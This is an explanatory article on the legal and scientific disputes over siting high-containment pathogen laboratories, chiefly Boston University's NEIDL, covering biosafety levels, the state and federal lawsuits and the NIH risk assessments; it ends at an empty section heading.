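# Local siting disputes over high-containment pathogen laboratories whose failures could spread worldwide

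## What are high-containment laboratories, and what harm could escape from them?

In high-containment laboratories, scientists work with dangerous pathogens (disease-causing bacteria and viruses) behind barriers meant to keep them from escaping. Researchers study how these pathogens cause diseases such as Ebola, plague and anthrax, and develop vaccines, treatments and diagnostic tests. Each laboratory relies on the firefighters and hospitals of the town around it, but a few of the pathogens inside could infect people or animals on other continents if they escaped.

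Americans have argued over that mismatch for years at two sites. One is the National Emerging Infectious Diseases Laboratories (NEIDL), which Boston University built in Boston's South End. The other is the National Bio and Agro-Defense Facility (NBAF) in Manhattan, Kansas, a federal laboratory for livestock diseases and diseases that pass between animals and people. Both disputes depend on what the barriers can stop and what each pathogen would do if it got past them.

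### The four biosafety levels and the barriers

American laboratories grade their precautions on a scale of four biosafety levels (BSL), and high-containment laboratories operate at level 3 or 4. Two federal health agencies, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), define the levels in a joint manual. *Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2026), a report by GAO, the auditing arm of Congress, notes that the manual is advice, not law. Institutions often base their own rules on it, though. Binding rules apply to "select agents", the especially dangerous pathogens and toxins on a federal list, which organizations may hold only if they register with the government. The table condenses GAO's summary of the levels and adds some examples.

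| Level | Pathogens it suits | Typical precautions | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| BSL-1 | Well-understood microbes that do not usually make healthy adults ill | Coat, gloves and eye protection; work on an open bench | Harmless strains of *E. coli* |
| BSL-2 | Moderate hazards that can cause disease if inhaled, swallowed or splashed on skin | A ventilated safety cabinet for any step that could splash or make a mist | *Salmonella*, hepatitis B virus |
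| BSL-3 | Pathogens that may travel through the air and cause potentially lethal disease | All work inside a cabinet; respirators where needed | Anthrax and plague bacteria, 1918 influenza virus, SARS coronavirus |
| BSL-4 | Pathogens with a high risk of airborne infection that cause life-threatening disease and have no vaccine or treatment | Airtight rooms, filtered exhaust air, full-body suits | Ebola, Marburg and Nipah viruses |

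The BSL-4 rooms in Boston illustrate how the barriers fit together. Saris (2013) described them in *Allen et al v. National Institutes of Health et al*, a federal court ruling on the laboratory. The rooms are in the building's interior and structurally separate from the rest of it, so damage to the outer walls need not reach them. The ventilation system keeps the air pressure in the rooms lower than the pressure outside them, so air flows in through any gap rather than out. People enter through airlocks, and an interlock prevents more than one door from opening at a time.

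Air that leaves the rooms must pass through two high-efficiency particulate air (HEPA) filters. Each filter removes at least 99.97 percent of particles 0.3 micrometers across, so at most 3 in 10,000 get through. If the second filter removed the same share of the particles that the first missed, about 9 in 100 million would get through both. That figure would not hold if a filter were torn or a bad gasket let air go around it.

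Workers in a BSL-4 suit laboratory wear one-piece suits that take in clean air through a hose. The pressure is higher in the suit than in the room, so if a glove tears, air blows out and keeps the room's air from entering. When leaving, workers take a chemical shower in the suit, remove it in a separate room and then take an ordinary shower. (Some BSL-4 laboratories instead keep all work inside sealed cabinets with built-in gloves.) Staff also sterilize solid waste and treat wastewater before either leaves the containment area. In Boston, nobody may work alone with BSL-3 or BSL-4 pathogens.

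These barriers work on pathogens that travel in air, in water or on surfaces. They do much less to stop a worker who has been infected without noticing from carrying the pathogen out at the end of the day. For this reason, NIH's *Final Supplementary Risk Assessment Reader's Guide* (2012), a short companion to the agency's main study of the Boston laboratory, separates primary infections from secondary ones. A primary infection comes from direct exposure to the escaped pathogen, and a secondary infection comes from a person who already has the disease. Whether secondary infections occur depends far more on the pathogen than on the building.

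### Deadliness and spread

The four levels are at best a very incomplete ranking of danger to the public, and BSL-4 laboratories are not necessarily the most dangerous. The NIH guide describes BSL-4 pathogens as posing "a high individual risk of aerosol-transmitted laboratory infections" and life-threatening disease. The individual here is the laboratory worker, who can inhale the fine mist thrown up by a centrifuge or a dropped flask. A virus that infects a worker this way may hardly ever spread through the air from one patient to another.

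A National Research Council committee made the same point to the NIH in 2007 while reviewing a draft risk study for Boston. In the letter that Saris quotes, the committee wrote that some BSL-3 agents may pose more serious risks than those at BSL-4. It explained that pathogens go into BSL-4 because they cause deadly disease that doctors cannot treat, "not because they are highly infectious and cause widespread disease."

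Ebola is among the deadliest viruses known, and laboratories still handle it at BSL-4, the top level, even though American regulators approved a vaccine against one species of the virus in 2019. But the evidence before the court tied transmission to direct contact with infected people, so nurses with good protective equipment can care for a patient in relative safety, and health workers can break a chain of infection by finding and isolating the sick. Scientists have suggested that the virus could also spread through the air.

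The 1918 influenza virus and the coronavirus that causes severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) both spread through the air, and laboratories handle both at BSL-3, one level below Ebola. The 1918 virus killed a smaller share of the people it infected than Ebola does, but it infected so many that it killed tens of millions. People can pass on influenza shortly before they feel ill, so isolating patients works poorly against it. SARS patients mostly became infectious once they were visibly sick, which is a large part of why health authorities were able to stop the 2003 outbreak after it had reached more than two dozen countries.

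Ebola can still cause a large outbreak through contact alone where cases go unrecognized or clinics lack protective gear. KFF Health News' *American scientists see prosecutions as part of federal campaign against them* (2026) described the world in July 2026 as facing "one of its worst Ebola epidemics." But in a city with well-equipped hospitals, a case of Ebola is much easier to manage than a case of a new airborne influenza.

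Biosafety levels describe precautions, but health agencies also sort the pathogens themselves into four risk groups, which do take the public into account. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* (Garbuglia, Zulian and colleagues, 2026) defines a Risk Group 3 pathogen as one that carries a high risk to the individual but a low risk to the community, and a Risk Group 4 pathogen as one that carries a high risk to both. The groups combine several factors, including severity, transmissibility and the availability of treatment, so a pathogen that spreads very well can be placed in Risk Group 3 because drugs or vaccines might help against it. American guidelines place the 1918 virus in that group, although "low risk to the community" poorly describes a virus that caused the worst influenza pandemic on record.

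According to the NIH guide, the lawsuits over the Boston laboratory raised specific questions about its BSL-4 space, which is a small part of the building. Seven of the 13 pathogens the NIH later chose for a fuller study were BSL-3 agents, including the 1918 influenza virus and the SARS coronavirus. By the committee's reasoning, a community that won a ban on only BSL-4 work could remove the most frightening diseases but keep the ones most likely to spread worldwide.

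### Three kinds of harm

If anthrax spores escaped through a broken filter, the wind would carry them, and some of the people downwind who inhaled enough of them would fall ill. Many of those people would die without prompt treatment, but they would not infect their families or nurses. The disease would therefore be limited to people the spores reached directly, and the danger would fall with distance as the cloud thinned. In this kind of accident, called a point-source release, the laboratory's neighbors bear the risk, so the number of people living nearby matters a great deal.

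The anthrax letters of 2001 carried spores to several states and killed five people, but nobody caught anthrax from a patient.

If an escaped pathogen is contagious, the number of cases depends on R, the average number of people each infected person goes on to infect. One initial case leads on average to R cases in the next round, R² in the round after that, and so on. If R is below 1, the rounds shrink and the expected total, counting the first case, is 1/(1 − R), or two cases when R is 0.5. If R is above 1, the rounds grow. With R at 2, the tenth round alone has about a thousand new infections. This calculation doesn't include distance from the laboratory. Chance matters a lot at the start because R is only an average and the first patient may infect nobody, so not every escape of a contagious pathogen starts an epidemic. Public health measures can also lower R. Once infections have spread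 to several cities, though, it no longer matters much where the first one occurred.

Foot-and-mouth disease is contagious in this sense, but among animals such as cattle, pigs and sheep, and it almost never harms people. Garbuglia and colleagues describe a 2007 outbreak in the United Kingdom that investigators linked to a damaged wastewater pipe at a high-containment site. The strain dated from 1967 and was still used by vaccine makers but was not circulating anywhere in the world, so a laboratory was the obvious source. Such an outbreak can cause economic damage far beyond the infected area, because importing countries commonly stop buying meat and live animals from all or much of the affected country. A rancher a thousand miles from the nearest sick cow can lose export sales overnight. Governments know how to end these outbreaks, by slaughtering exposed herds and banning the movement of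 livestock, but a national authority has to do it because a county cannot.

The remaining case is a human pandemic, and the standard example is the 1918 influenza virus. People can spread such a virus through airports as readily as through the streets around the laboratory, and culling, which is used against livestock diseases, is not an option. Countries can slow the disease at the border, but few can keep it out for long.

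Of these three harms, a local boundary can contain only the anthrax release, and even that only roughly. An animal epidemic requires a boundary around a country, and no boundary is reliable for a pandemic. This distinction has already mattered in court. In 2006 a Massachusetts judge rejected a state environmental report on the Boston laboratory, in part because, according to Saris, it had not considered any worst case in which a contagious pathogen escaped.

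### The expansion after 2001

Before 1990 the United States had only two operating BSL-4 laboratories, the strictest kind, run by the Army at Fort Detrick in Maryland and by the CDC in Atlanta. Institutions built three more in the 1990s. Within about six years of the September 2001 attacks, another ten were finished, under construction or planned. These are GAO's figures, as relayed in *Oversight Without Obstruction*, a 2008 article. *High-Containment Biosafety Laboratories*, GAO's 2007 testimony to Congress, attributed the growth to emerging diseases and the threat of bioterrorism.

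The NIH guide gives the government's reasons for funding more high-containment laboratories. After the anthrax letters, which came a few weeks after the September 2001 attacks, federal officials began to focus on vaccines and treatments against pathogens that someone might release deliberately. By February 2002 the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, the part of the NIH that funds such research, had convened a panel of scientists, who concluded that a shortage of BSL-3 and BSL-4 space was holding the work back. Congress and the administration ordered a major expansion of research that year. SARS emerged that autumn, and around the same time it became clear that H5N1 avian influenza had moved from birds to people. Both strengthened the case for more laboratories, apart from the threat of terrorism. On September 30, 2003, the institute awarded construction grants to 11 American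 research institutions. Nine grants were for regional laboratories with space up to BSL-3, and two were for national laboratories with BSL-4 space. Boston University won one of the latter, worth $128 million.

More laboratories allow more research on dangerous diseases, but they also give more people access to the pathogens and create more chances for a mistake. *Oversight Without Obstruction* describes a growing debate over whether the country needed so many.

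### How many there are now

The best official figure for the United States comes from the annual report of the Federal Select Agent Program, which enforces the rules on listed pathogens. At the end of 2024, eight organizations had approval to work with select agents at BSL-4. Five were federal, two academic and one a private nonprofit. Another 181 approvals covered BSL-3 work, and some organizations held both kinds. These figures count organizations, not laboratories, and one organization can run many rooms or buildings.

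Garbuglia and colleagues cite a survey that found 3,515 BSL-3 laboratories in 149 countries, 47 percent of them in the United States. That would be about 1,650 U.S. laboratories, far above the count of 181. Part of the difference is that a laboratory with no select agents, such as one that studies tuberculosis, does not have to register with the program. The exact number is unknown. *Mapping Biosafety Level 3 Laboratories by Publications*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, set out to locate these laboratories through their scientific papers because no comprehensive list existed.

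GAO reported in February 2026 that 19 countries and Taiwan had BSL-4 laboratories and that four more countries were planning or building them. Garbuglia and colleagues, writing in September 2026, found published totals of 43, 69 and 110 for the laboratories themselves, and noted that no international registry exists to check them against. The totals differ partly because they use different definitions. King's College London's *Boom in labs handling dangerous pathogens* (2023), which gave the figure of 69 and reported a rise of ten in two years, included laboratories still under construction or in planning. GAO's count of countries is safer to rely on because it separates working laboratories from planned ones.

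Most of the new construction is in Asia, and about three quarters of the BSL-4 laboratories already operating are in cities, according to King's College London's *Global BioLabs Report 2023*.

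## How was the Boston laboratory approved, challenged and opened?

The site's developer first described its plans to the state in 1999, and Boston University received its last permit for BSL-4 work in December 2017. In those 18 years no single body had to decide whether Boston should host the laboratory. The NIH decided whether to fund it, a state official decided whether the developer had studied the laboratory's effects well enough, and city agencies had their own permits to grant or refuse. Residents could comment and sue, and judges decided whether the NIH and the state official had followed the law.

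### The state review begins without a laboratory

Massachusetts reviews large projects under the Massachusetts Environmental Policy Act (MEPA), which applied here because the developer needed state permits and was receiving state money. The developer first files a short notice describing the project. The state's secretary of environmental affairs then decides whether the developer must write an environmental impact report, and on what subjects. Anyone may comment on the draft and final versions, and the secretary issues a certificate stating whether each is adequate. A finding of adequacy means only that the agencies that issue permits have the information they need, and doesn't approve the project.

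The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Allen v. Boston Redevelopment Authority* (2007) gives the early history. In August 1999 University Associates filed its notice for the second phase of a research park in the South End. University Associates was a partnership between Boston University's trustees and a foundation controlled by the neighboring Boston Medical Center. The notice described two research buildings, a parking facility and a helipad. It didn't mention a BSL-4 laboratory, and the federal program that would pay for one didn't exist yet. The secretary asked for a report on matters such as traffic, air quality, sewers and historic buildings.

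By 2003 the project had changed. The NIH had invited proposals for a national laboratory in October 2002, and on September 30, 2003 it awarded the university $128 million. The developer had asked the state whether the 1999 instructions still applied, and an assistant secretary replied that they did, as long as the draft report fully described the changes.

The developer filed that draft on the day of the grant. It covered traffic, wind, shadows and solar glare, but not the research or how an escaped pathogen might affect the neighborhood. Its only information about the laboratory was that a parcel once meant for a hotel would be used for other purposes, to meet the new safety and security requirements.

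The NIH had committed its money before anyone had published a study of the danger. State and city agencies and residents commented on a draft report that contained nothing about pathogens. Alternatives for Community & Environment (ACE), a group based in Roxbury, the neighborhood next to the South End, objected at length and asked the developer to consider less crowded locations. The secretary certified the draft anyway in December 2003, but told the developer that its final report should examine a "worst case" failure of containment and respond to the public comments, ACE's letter in particular.

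### The anthrax "worst case"

For the final report, filed in July 2004, the developer's consultants considered a case in which someone dropped a container of dried anthrax and every containment system then failed. Of ten billion spores, about 400,000 would float in the air and be small enough to inhale, and the exhaust system would blow them out of the building over half an hour. A person who stood at the worst spot the whole time would inhale an average of 0.0024 spores. The consultants reasoned that nobody can inhale part of a spore, so the risk was practically zero. But an average of 0.0024 means that about one person in 400 would inhale a whole spore. Their conclusion still holds, because a single spore very rarely causes disease.

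The real trouble was the choice of pathogen. Anthrax does not pass between people, so the consultants had studied a point-source release and left out contagion altogether. The report touched on infected workers, escaped animals, theft and terrorism, and dismissed each risk as insignificant or negligible, without working out what would follow if a contagious pathogen got out. It also gave ACE no answer about other locations. (The developer did tell another neighborhood group that a rural site would lose the benefit of Boston's shared intellectual and capital resources.)

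The secretary certified this report too, in November 2004. Three months later, the university disclosed that three of its scientists had caught tularemia in another of its laboratories, but the secretary didn't reopen the review.

Ten residents sued, and in August 2006 Judge Ralph Gants of the Superior Court threw out the certificate as "arbitrary and capricious," the legal term for a decision without a rational basis. A university spokeswoman defended the review as reasonable and promised an appeal, according to *Court Orders Review for BU's Bio Lab* (2006). That September, without waiting for the appeal, a new secretary ordered the developer to study the release of a contagious pathogen and at least one alternative site in a less crowded area.

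### What the state's highest court decided

On appeal, the developer argued that MEPA covers only damage that is "likely," and that damage from a BSL-4 laboratory was unlikely because a release was unlikely. The court ruled on December 13, 2007, that if a release would probably do damage, the developer had to study it, "even if the chances are remote" that one would ever occur.

The court defined "likely" as reasonably to be expected in the circumstances, and it found it extraordinarily likely that an escaped pathogen would do damage in a crowded city. It also noted that state rules kept infectious materials out of the main highway tunnels, so deliveries would probably go through local streets.

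The court decided the question of location on narrower grounds. The secretary had told the developer to respond to ACE, which had asked repeatedly about other sites, but the developer never addressed the question, even to say that no other site was feasible.

Eliason and Richmond (2008), in *Supreme Judicial Court Finds MEPA Certification Arbitrary*, a note for lawyers, called the decision in the residents' favor unusual because the secretary typically has so much discretion. Justice Robert Cordy agreed with the result but tried to limit it. He thought the secretary had erred by asking for two studies and then certifying a report that lacked them, but that MEPA had not obliged her to ask for them. If it had, he warned, hospitals, nursing homes, prisons and even food plants might also have to prepare worst-case scenarios for contagion. His reading matters to future neighbors of such laboratories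 because it means a secretary who never asks about pathogens is unlikely to lose in court.

Tufts University, the American Society for Microbiology and associations of property developers submitted briefs in the case. The neighboring city of Newton also filed one, jointly with a peace group. A contagious disease could have spread from Boston to Newton within hours, but Newton had no vote and no permit to grant or refuse, and its only part in the case was the brief. No other city or town filed one, and nobody was required to consult the distant places that a pandemic would also reach.

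Construction continued despite the ruling and ended in September 2008, but the ruling helped keep most of the finished building closed. In 2011 the university asked the state for a waiver, claiming hardship because it had invested nearly $200 million, including federal money, in a facility that sat unused. The Conservation Law Foundation (2011), an environmental group that opposed the laboratory, answered that the university's own inadequate reports had mainly caused the delay.

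### The federal lawsuit

The NIH had separate duties under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA). Before taking a major action that will significantly affect the environment, a federal agency must publish a statement of the likely effects and the alternatives. Courts then ask whether the agency took a "hard look" at the consequences, meaning that it gathered the relevant evidence and gave rational reasons for its decision. As Saris explained, quoting the Supreme Court, NEPA prevents "uninformed – rather than unwise – agency action," so an agency can find that a project will do harm and still go ahead.

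The NIH published its statement in December 2005, more than two years after the grant. The statement compared only two options, building in Boston and not building. In May 2006 the Conservation Law Foundation sued on behalf of five Black and Puerto Rican residents, as Miller reported in *NIH sued by Boston biolab foes*, and the plaintiffs asked Judge Patti Saris to block the funding. At a hearing that September she said she believed the NIH would do everything it could to make the laboratory safe, but that "people make mistakes."

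By then Gants had ruled in the state case, and the NIH offered to study the risks again. Saris put off her decision until that study was done, which took almost six years. At a community meeting in October 2006, 50 to 60 people berated NIH officials for giving too little notice and too few answers, according to Miller's *Boston biolab plan will be reassessed*. The next year the National Research Council committee found the NIH's first draft "not sound and credible." The NIH then appointed a second panel of 16 experts and published its Final Supplementary Risk Assessment in July 2012. It found a very low risk to the public, slightly higher in Boston than at a suburban or rural site.

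The residents still objected. In the Conservation Law Foundation's *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2013), they argued, among other things, that the country might no longer need the laboratory. The NIH's case for it still rested on the 2002 scientific panel, and institutions had built a lot of high-containment space since then. In 2010 the residents had sent the NIH a paper arguing that modern methods needed fewer live pathogens. The NIH replied that it agreed with the 2002 panel and that the need "continues to be essential." This was a very weak answer to the residents' evidence, but Saris accepted it because Congress had mandated the research expansion and later expert bodies had supported more laboratories.

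#### Density

The residents' next argument concerned population density. An infected worker in Boston might go home on a crowded train, whereas one in the country would probably drive, and the NIH had left public transportation out of its calculations. Saris found that this argument had "greater force" than the previous one. But the NIH said that no reliable research allowed it to quantify the effect, both expert panels had advised against analysis that the scientific literature couldn't support, and the NIH had discussed the problem in words. Saris deferred to the NIH, as federal judges usually do with agencies on scientific questions.

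Saris also reasoned that any extra risk from transit did not justify blocking the funds, because Greater Boston already had 11 BSL-3 laboratories and the airborne viruses most likely to spread on a train were BSL-3 agents. This reason is less convincing than her first. The existence of 11 laboratories does not show that a twelfth adds little danger, and she didn't say whether any of them worked with SARS or the 1918 influenza virus.

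#### Race and income

A 1994 presidential order directed federal agencies to identify and address disproportionate harm to minority and low-income people, a concern known as environmental justice. The order gave nobody a right to sue, but a federal appeals court had held that once an agency includes an environmental justice analysis in its environmental study, judges can review it like any other part of the study, and Saris did so.

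Nobody disputed the demographics of the area around the laboratory. Within 10 kilometers of the Boston site, 51 percent of census tracts had a larger minority share than the nation, and 53 percent had a higher poverty rate. Around the suburban site in Tyngsborough, Massachusetts, the figures were 22 and 24 percent. Around the rural site in Peterborough, New Hampshire, both figures were zero.

The residents complained that the NIH had described the population without assessing how badly a disease would hurt it. They argued that poorer people more often live in crowded homes, ride buses and have illnesses that make them more susceptible to infection. They also objected to the 10-kilometer circle because it included poor neighborhoods in the city of Lowell, which made the suburban site look more like Boston. The National Research Council committee supported the first complaint in its last review,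 calling the missing discussion of susceptibility a "significant short-coming."

In the final version, the NIH acknowledged that poor health and lack of access to care could make these communities more vulnerable, but it still found no disproportionate effect. It argued that direct exposure was very unlikely for anyone, even people close to the laboratory, and that an infected worker would mainly endanger his or her own contacts, who might live anywhere. Saris held that the NIH had considered the issue and that this was sufficient. On the circle, she quoted the lead plaintiff, Klare Allen, who had told a public meeting that an accident would affect everyone within ten miles.

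The NIH was probably right that living next door matters little once a disease is contagious. But crowding and untreated illness would still make an outbreak worse in poor neighborhoods, so people there would face a greater risk of harm even if their chance of exposure were the same as everyone else's. The residents also objected to how the site had been chosen, and Saris herself found that the NIH had prepared its original statement with little public input.

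#### Secrecy and consultation

The residents also accused the university, and perhaps the NIH, of withholding facts. The university had sold the Tyngsborough site in 2008, four years before the NIH published a study comparing it with Boston. Boston Medical Center, the hospital that would treat an infected worker, had withdrawn from the project in 2010, but the public didn't learn of it until November 2012. Saris saw no persuasive evidence that anyone had meant to mislead. She wrote that the hospital would still provide emergency care, and that the suburban comparison was still useful because the NIH could have refused to fund the university if that kind of site had proved better.

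The NIH kept its study of terrorism and sabotage secret for security reasons. Saris read it privately, but the residents had to argue from a public summary. They claimed that Boston would be a more attractive target than a small town, without knowing that one scoring method in the sealed study had ranked Boston highest of the three sites. The study concluded that with extra security measures, the risk would be essentially the same at all three sites. That conclusion may have been right, but the residents had no chance to test the reasoning behind it.

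The residents said that the NIH had held many consultation meetings in Bethesda, Maryland, where it is based, or in parts of Boston far from the laboratory. The university's community liaison committee met at 9:30 on weekday mornings, and opponents who applied for seats were turned down or got no reply. Saris counted seven public meetings of the expert panel, two of them in Roxbury, and an evening hearing there in April 2012 at which more than 50 people spoke. The NIH had also published 682 pages of public comments and its responses. She found that this satisfied NEPA, which requires an agency to listen and reply but doesn't give the people who speak a vote.

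#### The ruling

Saris ruled for the NIH on September 30, 2013, exactly ten years after the grant. The residents lost mainly because they were challenging the study's assumptions, and the NIH could show that two groups of outside experts had reviewed its methods for years. The National Research Council committee's last letter described the study only as "now closer to reaching its goal" of being scientifically sound, but that was more than enough under the court's deferential test.

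The judge wrote that a less crowded site might have been wiser, but that choosing the site was not the court's job. She also thought the NIH should ideally have studied the risks properly before paying for any work there, though she saw no evidence that the result would have been different. That is a fair reading of the study's own numbers. But the NIH could have turned Boston down in 2003 at almost no cost. By 2012 the building had been finished for four years, Tyngsborough was no longer available, and a refusal would have meant leaving much of an expensive laboratory shut.

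### The council vote and the last permits

The state had approved BSL-3 and BSL-4 research in March 2013, while the federal case was still pending. The residents' remaining options were a further challenge in state court and the Boston City Council, where Councilor Charles Yancey proposed an ordinance to ban BSL-4 work in the city. The courts in these cases could only order the agencies to do more studies, but the council could have prohibited the work outright. The ordinance would have blocked research on Ebola, which requires BSL-4, but not on the 1918 influenza virus, which is studied at BSL-3.

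The university argued in *BU Questions Claims Behind Ordinance to Ban BSL-4 Research* that the ban was unnecessary because the NIH's study had found the laboratory safe. After a long and crowded hearing in April, the council voted eight to five against the ban on May 14, 2014. The Blackstonian (2014), a community news site, described a "disturbing implication" for the laboratory's opponents.

The same day, Judge Janet Sanders of the Superior Court rejected the state challenge. She called the risk assessment process thorough, according to *NEIDL Takes Two Steps toward Full Operation*, an article in BU Today, the university's own news service. She noted that for each scenario the assessors assumed that "everything that could go wrong would go wrong" and then calculated the chance of that happening.

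BSL-4 research at the NEIDL still needed approval from the CDC and the Boston Public Health Commission, the city's health department. The CDC approved it in December 2016. In March 2017, university scientists presented their plans to the commission's advisory committee of biosafety experts and residents, as Boston University's *NEIDL Researchers Present Case for Next-Level Research* recounts. The committee could only recommend a decision to the commission, which approved the research in December 2017.

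Ronald Corley, the NEIDL's director, called the city's final permission "the last hurdle" to work on Ebola and Marburg viruses in BU Today's *NEIDL BSL-4 Lab Gets Green Light* (2017). He argued that the location was a benefit because the laboratory's researchers could draw on engineers, chemists and biologists across Boston. Another university official promised vaccines and treatments for people around the world. If that promise is kept, the benefits would reach as far as the worst risks, but a city agency gave the final permission and has kept a role in reviewing experiments.

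### Would the same lawsuits succeed today?

The federal suit failed in 2013 and would very likely fail faster now. In May 2025 the Supreme Court decided *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, a case about an 88-mile railway that would let producers in Utah send crude oil to Gulf Coast refineries (Kranz and Perls, 2025). A lower court had faulted the federal railroad regulator for not studying the effects of the extra drilling and refining. The justices reversed that ruling 8–0. They held that judges owe agencies substantial deference in NEPA cases, and that the regulator did not have to consider projects separate in time or place from the railway (SCOTUSblog, *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*).

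The rule that agencies need not study the effects of other projects wouldn't excuse them from studying a pathogen escape, because an outbreak even in a distant city would be an effect of the laboratory itself. The deference to agencies would hurt the residents more. Saris already deferred to the NIH on transit, and a judge today would have even less room to require a better model.

Challengers who win in court might also gain less. The law firm Perkins Coie notes in *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision* that under the new ruling, a judge who finds a review flawed need not always cancel the project's approval while the agency fixes it. The Court indicated that judges should generally leave an approval in place unless a fuller study might have led the agency to refuse. Under that standard, Saris's remark that an earlier review would probably not have changed the outcome would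 be close to a complete defense.

The government-wide regulations behind the residents' arguments have been repealed too. Issued by the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office, they required agencies to explore alternatives rigorously, disclose missing information and involve the public. The council withdrew them in February 2025 through an interim rule, *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations*, and made the repeal final in January 2026 with a rule of the same name. According to the law firm Pillsbury, each agency's own procedures are now the main framework. President Trump also revoked the 1994 environmental justice order in January 2025.

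Congress amended NEPA in 2023, and agencies must now generally finish a full environmental impact statement within two years and keep it to 150 pages, or 300 for an unusually complex project, not counting appendices. The Boston reassessment took nearly six years and ran to about 2,700 pages with its appendices. Residents complained that nobody could read it, so a page limit might have satisfied them, but a two-year deadline would have left little time for the outside experts who forced the NIH to start over.

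One federal claim that might still work is that the NIH considered too few alternatives. NEPA still requires a reasonable range, and in its 2005 environmental impact statement the NIH considered only building in Boston or not building at all. A judge could find that unreasonable, but would probably order another study.

The state suit has a better chance, because *Seven County* interprets a federal law and does not bind Massachusetts courts applying MEPA. The 2007 reading of "likely" damage helps anyone who lives near a proposed BSL-4 laboratory. A 2021 state law adds environmental justice protections by requiring a full impact report for many projects within a mile of low-income or minority neighborhoods, including an assessment of the health burdens residents already carry. This is much of what the South End residents wanted from the NIH. But MEPA applies only where a project needs a state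 permit, state money or some other state action. If judges adopt Cordy's narrower view, much will also depend on whether the secretary asks about contagion at the start.

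## Did the Boston location change the danger?

The South End residents based their case on the idea that an escaped pathogen would do more harm in a crowded city than in a small town. The NIH tested that idea twice. Its 2007 draft found Boston as safe as a suburban or rural site, or safer. Its 2012 study found Boston only slightly more dangerous. The first result deserves little weight because it came mostly from the way the NIH set up its computer model. The second result has a much better explanation, which is that people who live or work in small towns also travel out of them.

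### The 2007 draft

For the draft, the NIH simulated outbreaks in the South End and at two other university-owned sites, in suburban Tyngsborough and rural Peterborough. The diseases were Ebola, monkeypox, Sabia hemorrhagic fever and Rift Valley fever, which mosquitoes spread among livestock and people. Each simulation began with the pathogen already outside the laboratory. Jahnke (2007) reported in *NIH Study Supports South End Location for Biosafety Lab*, written for the university's news service, that the NIH found the chance of infection or death close to zero under realistic assumptions. Even in scenarios that the NIH considered exaggerated, Boston did at least as well as the other sites.

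Massachusetts's environmental secretary asked for an outside review of the science. In November the National Research Council (2007) judged the draft "not sound and credible" because its analyses didn't adequately support its conclusions. The committee had to rely on written answers from the NIH because the agency's lawyers had decided that the scientists behind the draft could not take questions at the committee's public meeting.

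The most damaging objection was that the diseases chosen, Ebola, monkeypox and Sabia fever, spread poorly between people. Their R (the average number of people each patient infects) is near or below 1, so outbreaks tend to die out anywhere. The simulated outbreaks were so small that the committee doubted the model could have shown a real difference between the sites. It wanted the NIH to study diseases that spread easily.

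The NIH had also assumed that monkeypox spreads even less than the evidence suggested. For the first patient, it used a rate of 8.3 infections per 100 contacts, taken from 11 years of data from the Congo. For every later patient, it cut the rate to 0.03 per 100 and gave no source for the change. At that rate, a patient would need more than 3,000 contacts to infect one other person on average. Yet the draft mentioned a natural outbreak in which the virus passed from person to person six times in a row.

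Other assumptions removed the differences between urban and rural areas. The NIH seemed to give everyone an average of ten contacts at workplaces and shops, regardless of how crowded the area was, and it assumed that staff would drive to work at all three sites. The committee also saw no evidence that the model could produce an epidemic, and suggested testing it on familiar diseases such as influenza and measles.

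The draft did find one difference, in Boston's favor. Rift Valley fever spread more in the suburban and rural simulations, but the NIH had included cattle in those simulations and none in Boston's. The committee saw no sign that the NIH had checked whether Boston had live-animal markets, as several other large cities do. It also questioned whether 200 runs of each simulation were enough, since models of this type can need more than a thousand.

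Massachusetts had asked for a scenario of accidental or deliberate release, but the draft didn't explicitly cover deliberate release. When the committee asked why, the National Institutes of Health began by explaining that it had prepared the draft under federal environmental law.

None of this showed that Boston was dangerous. The committee expected that the risk might be low at all three sites, and it warned readers not to treat its review as a judgment on laboratories in cities. NIH officials stressed that warning, according to Jahnke's *Scientists Fault Report on NEIDL*. On the day the review came out, Boston University Medical Center (2007) offered to help document that the South End was "as safe as or safer than alternative locations," a claim the NIH's draft could no longer support.

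### How the 2012 study worked

The NIH hired Tetra Tech, an environmental consulting firm, to start again with 13 pathogens. The analysts listed about 300 things that could go wrong, sorted them into 34 types and chose a few to represent the rest. According to Saris, they chose a needlestick, a tube that breaks in a centrifuge, an earthquake that flattens the building, an aircraft crash and a deliberate attack. The analysts studied transport accidents separately.

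For most of these events, they estimated how often it would happen, how much of the pathogen people would take in, how likely that dose was to infect them, and how many others those people might then infect. Each estimate fed into the next, so an early mistake would carry through to the final figure.

Needlesticks matter most for the public. The NIH guide reports that needlesticks or near misses typically happen at least once a year in high-containment laboratories. If the worker reports one, the laboratory can isolate him or her before the infection spreads. The danger comes when a worker doesn't notice the injury, or hides it, and goes home. The NIH estimated that this would happen once in 100 to 10,000 years, and assumed that the worker would always become infected.

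A centrifuge tube might break unnoticed once in 1 to 100 years, but BSL-3 workers wear respirators. The NIH expected such a break and a respirator failure to happen together once in 100 to 10,000 years. It found no plausible way for a centrifuge accident to expose BSL-4 workers in their air-supplied suits.

An earthquake would release pathogens from a single point, so the number of people nearby does affect the risk in this scenario. The NIH assumed that the building would collapse and lose all its barriers, an event it expected once in 10,000 to 1 million years. But the laboratory would hold only small amounts of each pathogen, and the open air would dilute them. The nearest members of the public, about 100 feet away, would take in at most one particle of Rift Valley fever virus on average, and far less than one of any other pathogen. Boston's density made a death from direct exposure more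 likely there than at the other sites, but the probability was very low at all of them.

The NIH needed a dose-response curve for each pathogen to convert a dose into a chance of infection. Scientists cannot ethically expose people to most of these pathogens, so the NIH used animal experiments and other published data where it could. It also questioned six experts in several rounds, showing them the group's anonymous answers after each round so they could revise their own. This procedure, called the Delphi method, is a reasonable way to fill gaps in the data, but it produces estimates based on judgment rather than measurement, even when the experts agree.

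Finally, the analysts asked how far an infection would spread. Four of the 13 pathogens, including anthrax, do not pass between people in any way that mattered to the study. Another four probably do, but rarely, and there was too little data to model them. Marburg virus is so similar to Ebola that the NIH didn't analyze it separately. That left plague, SARS, 1918 influenza and Ebola. For these the NIH used a branching model, in which each patient infects a random number of people, each of whom does the same. The NIH based the rates of spread on past outbreaks and estimated the chances of outbreaks of different sizes.

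### The estimates

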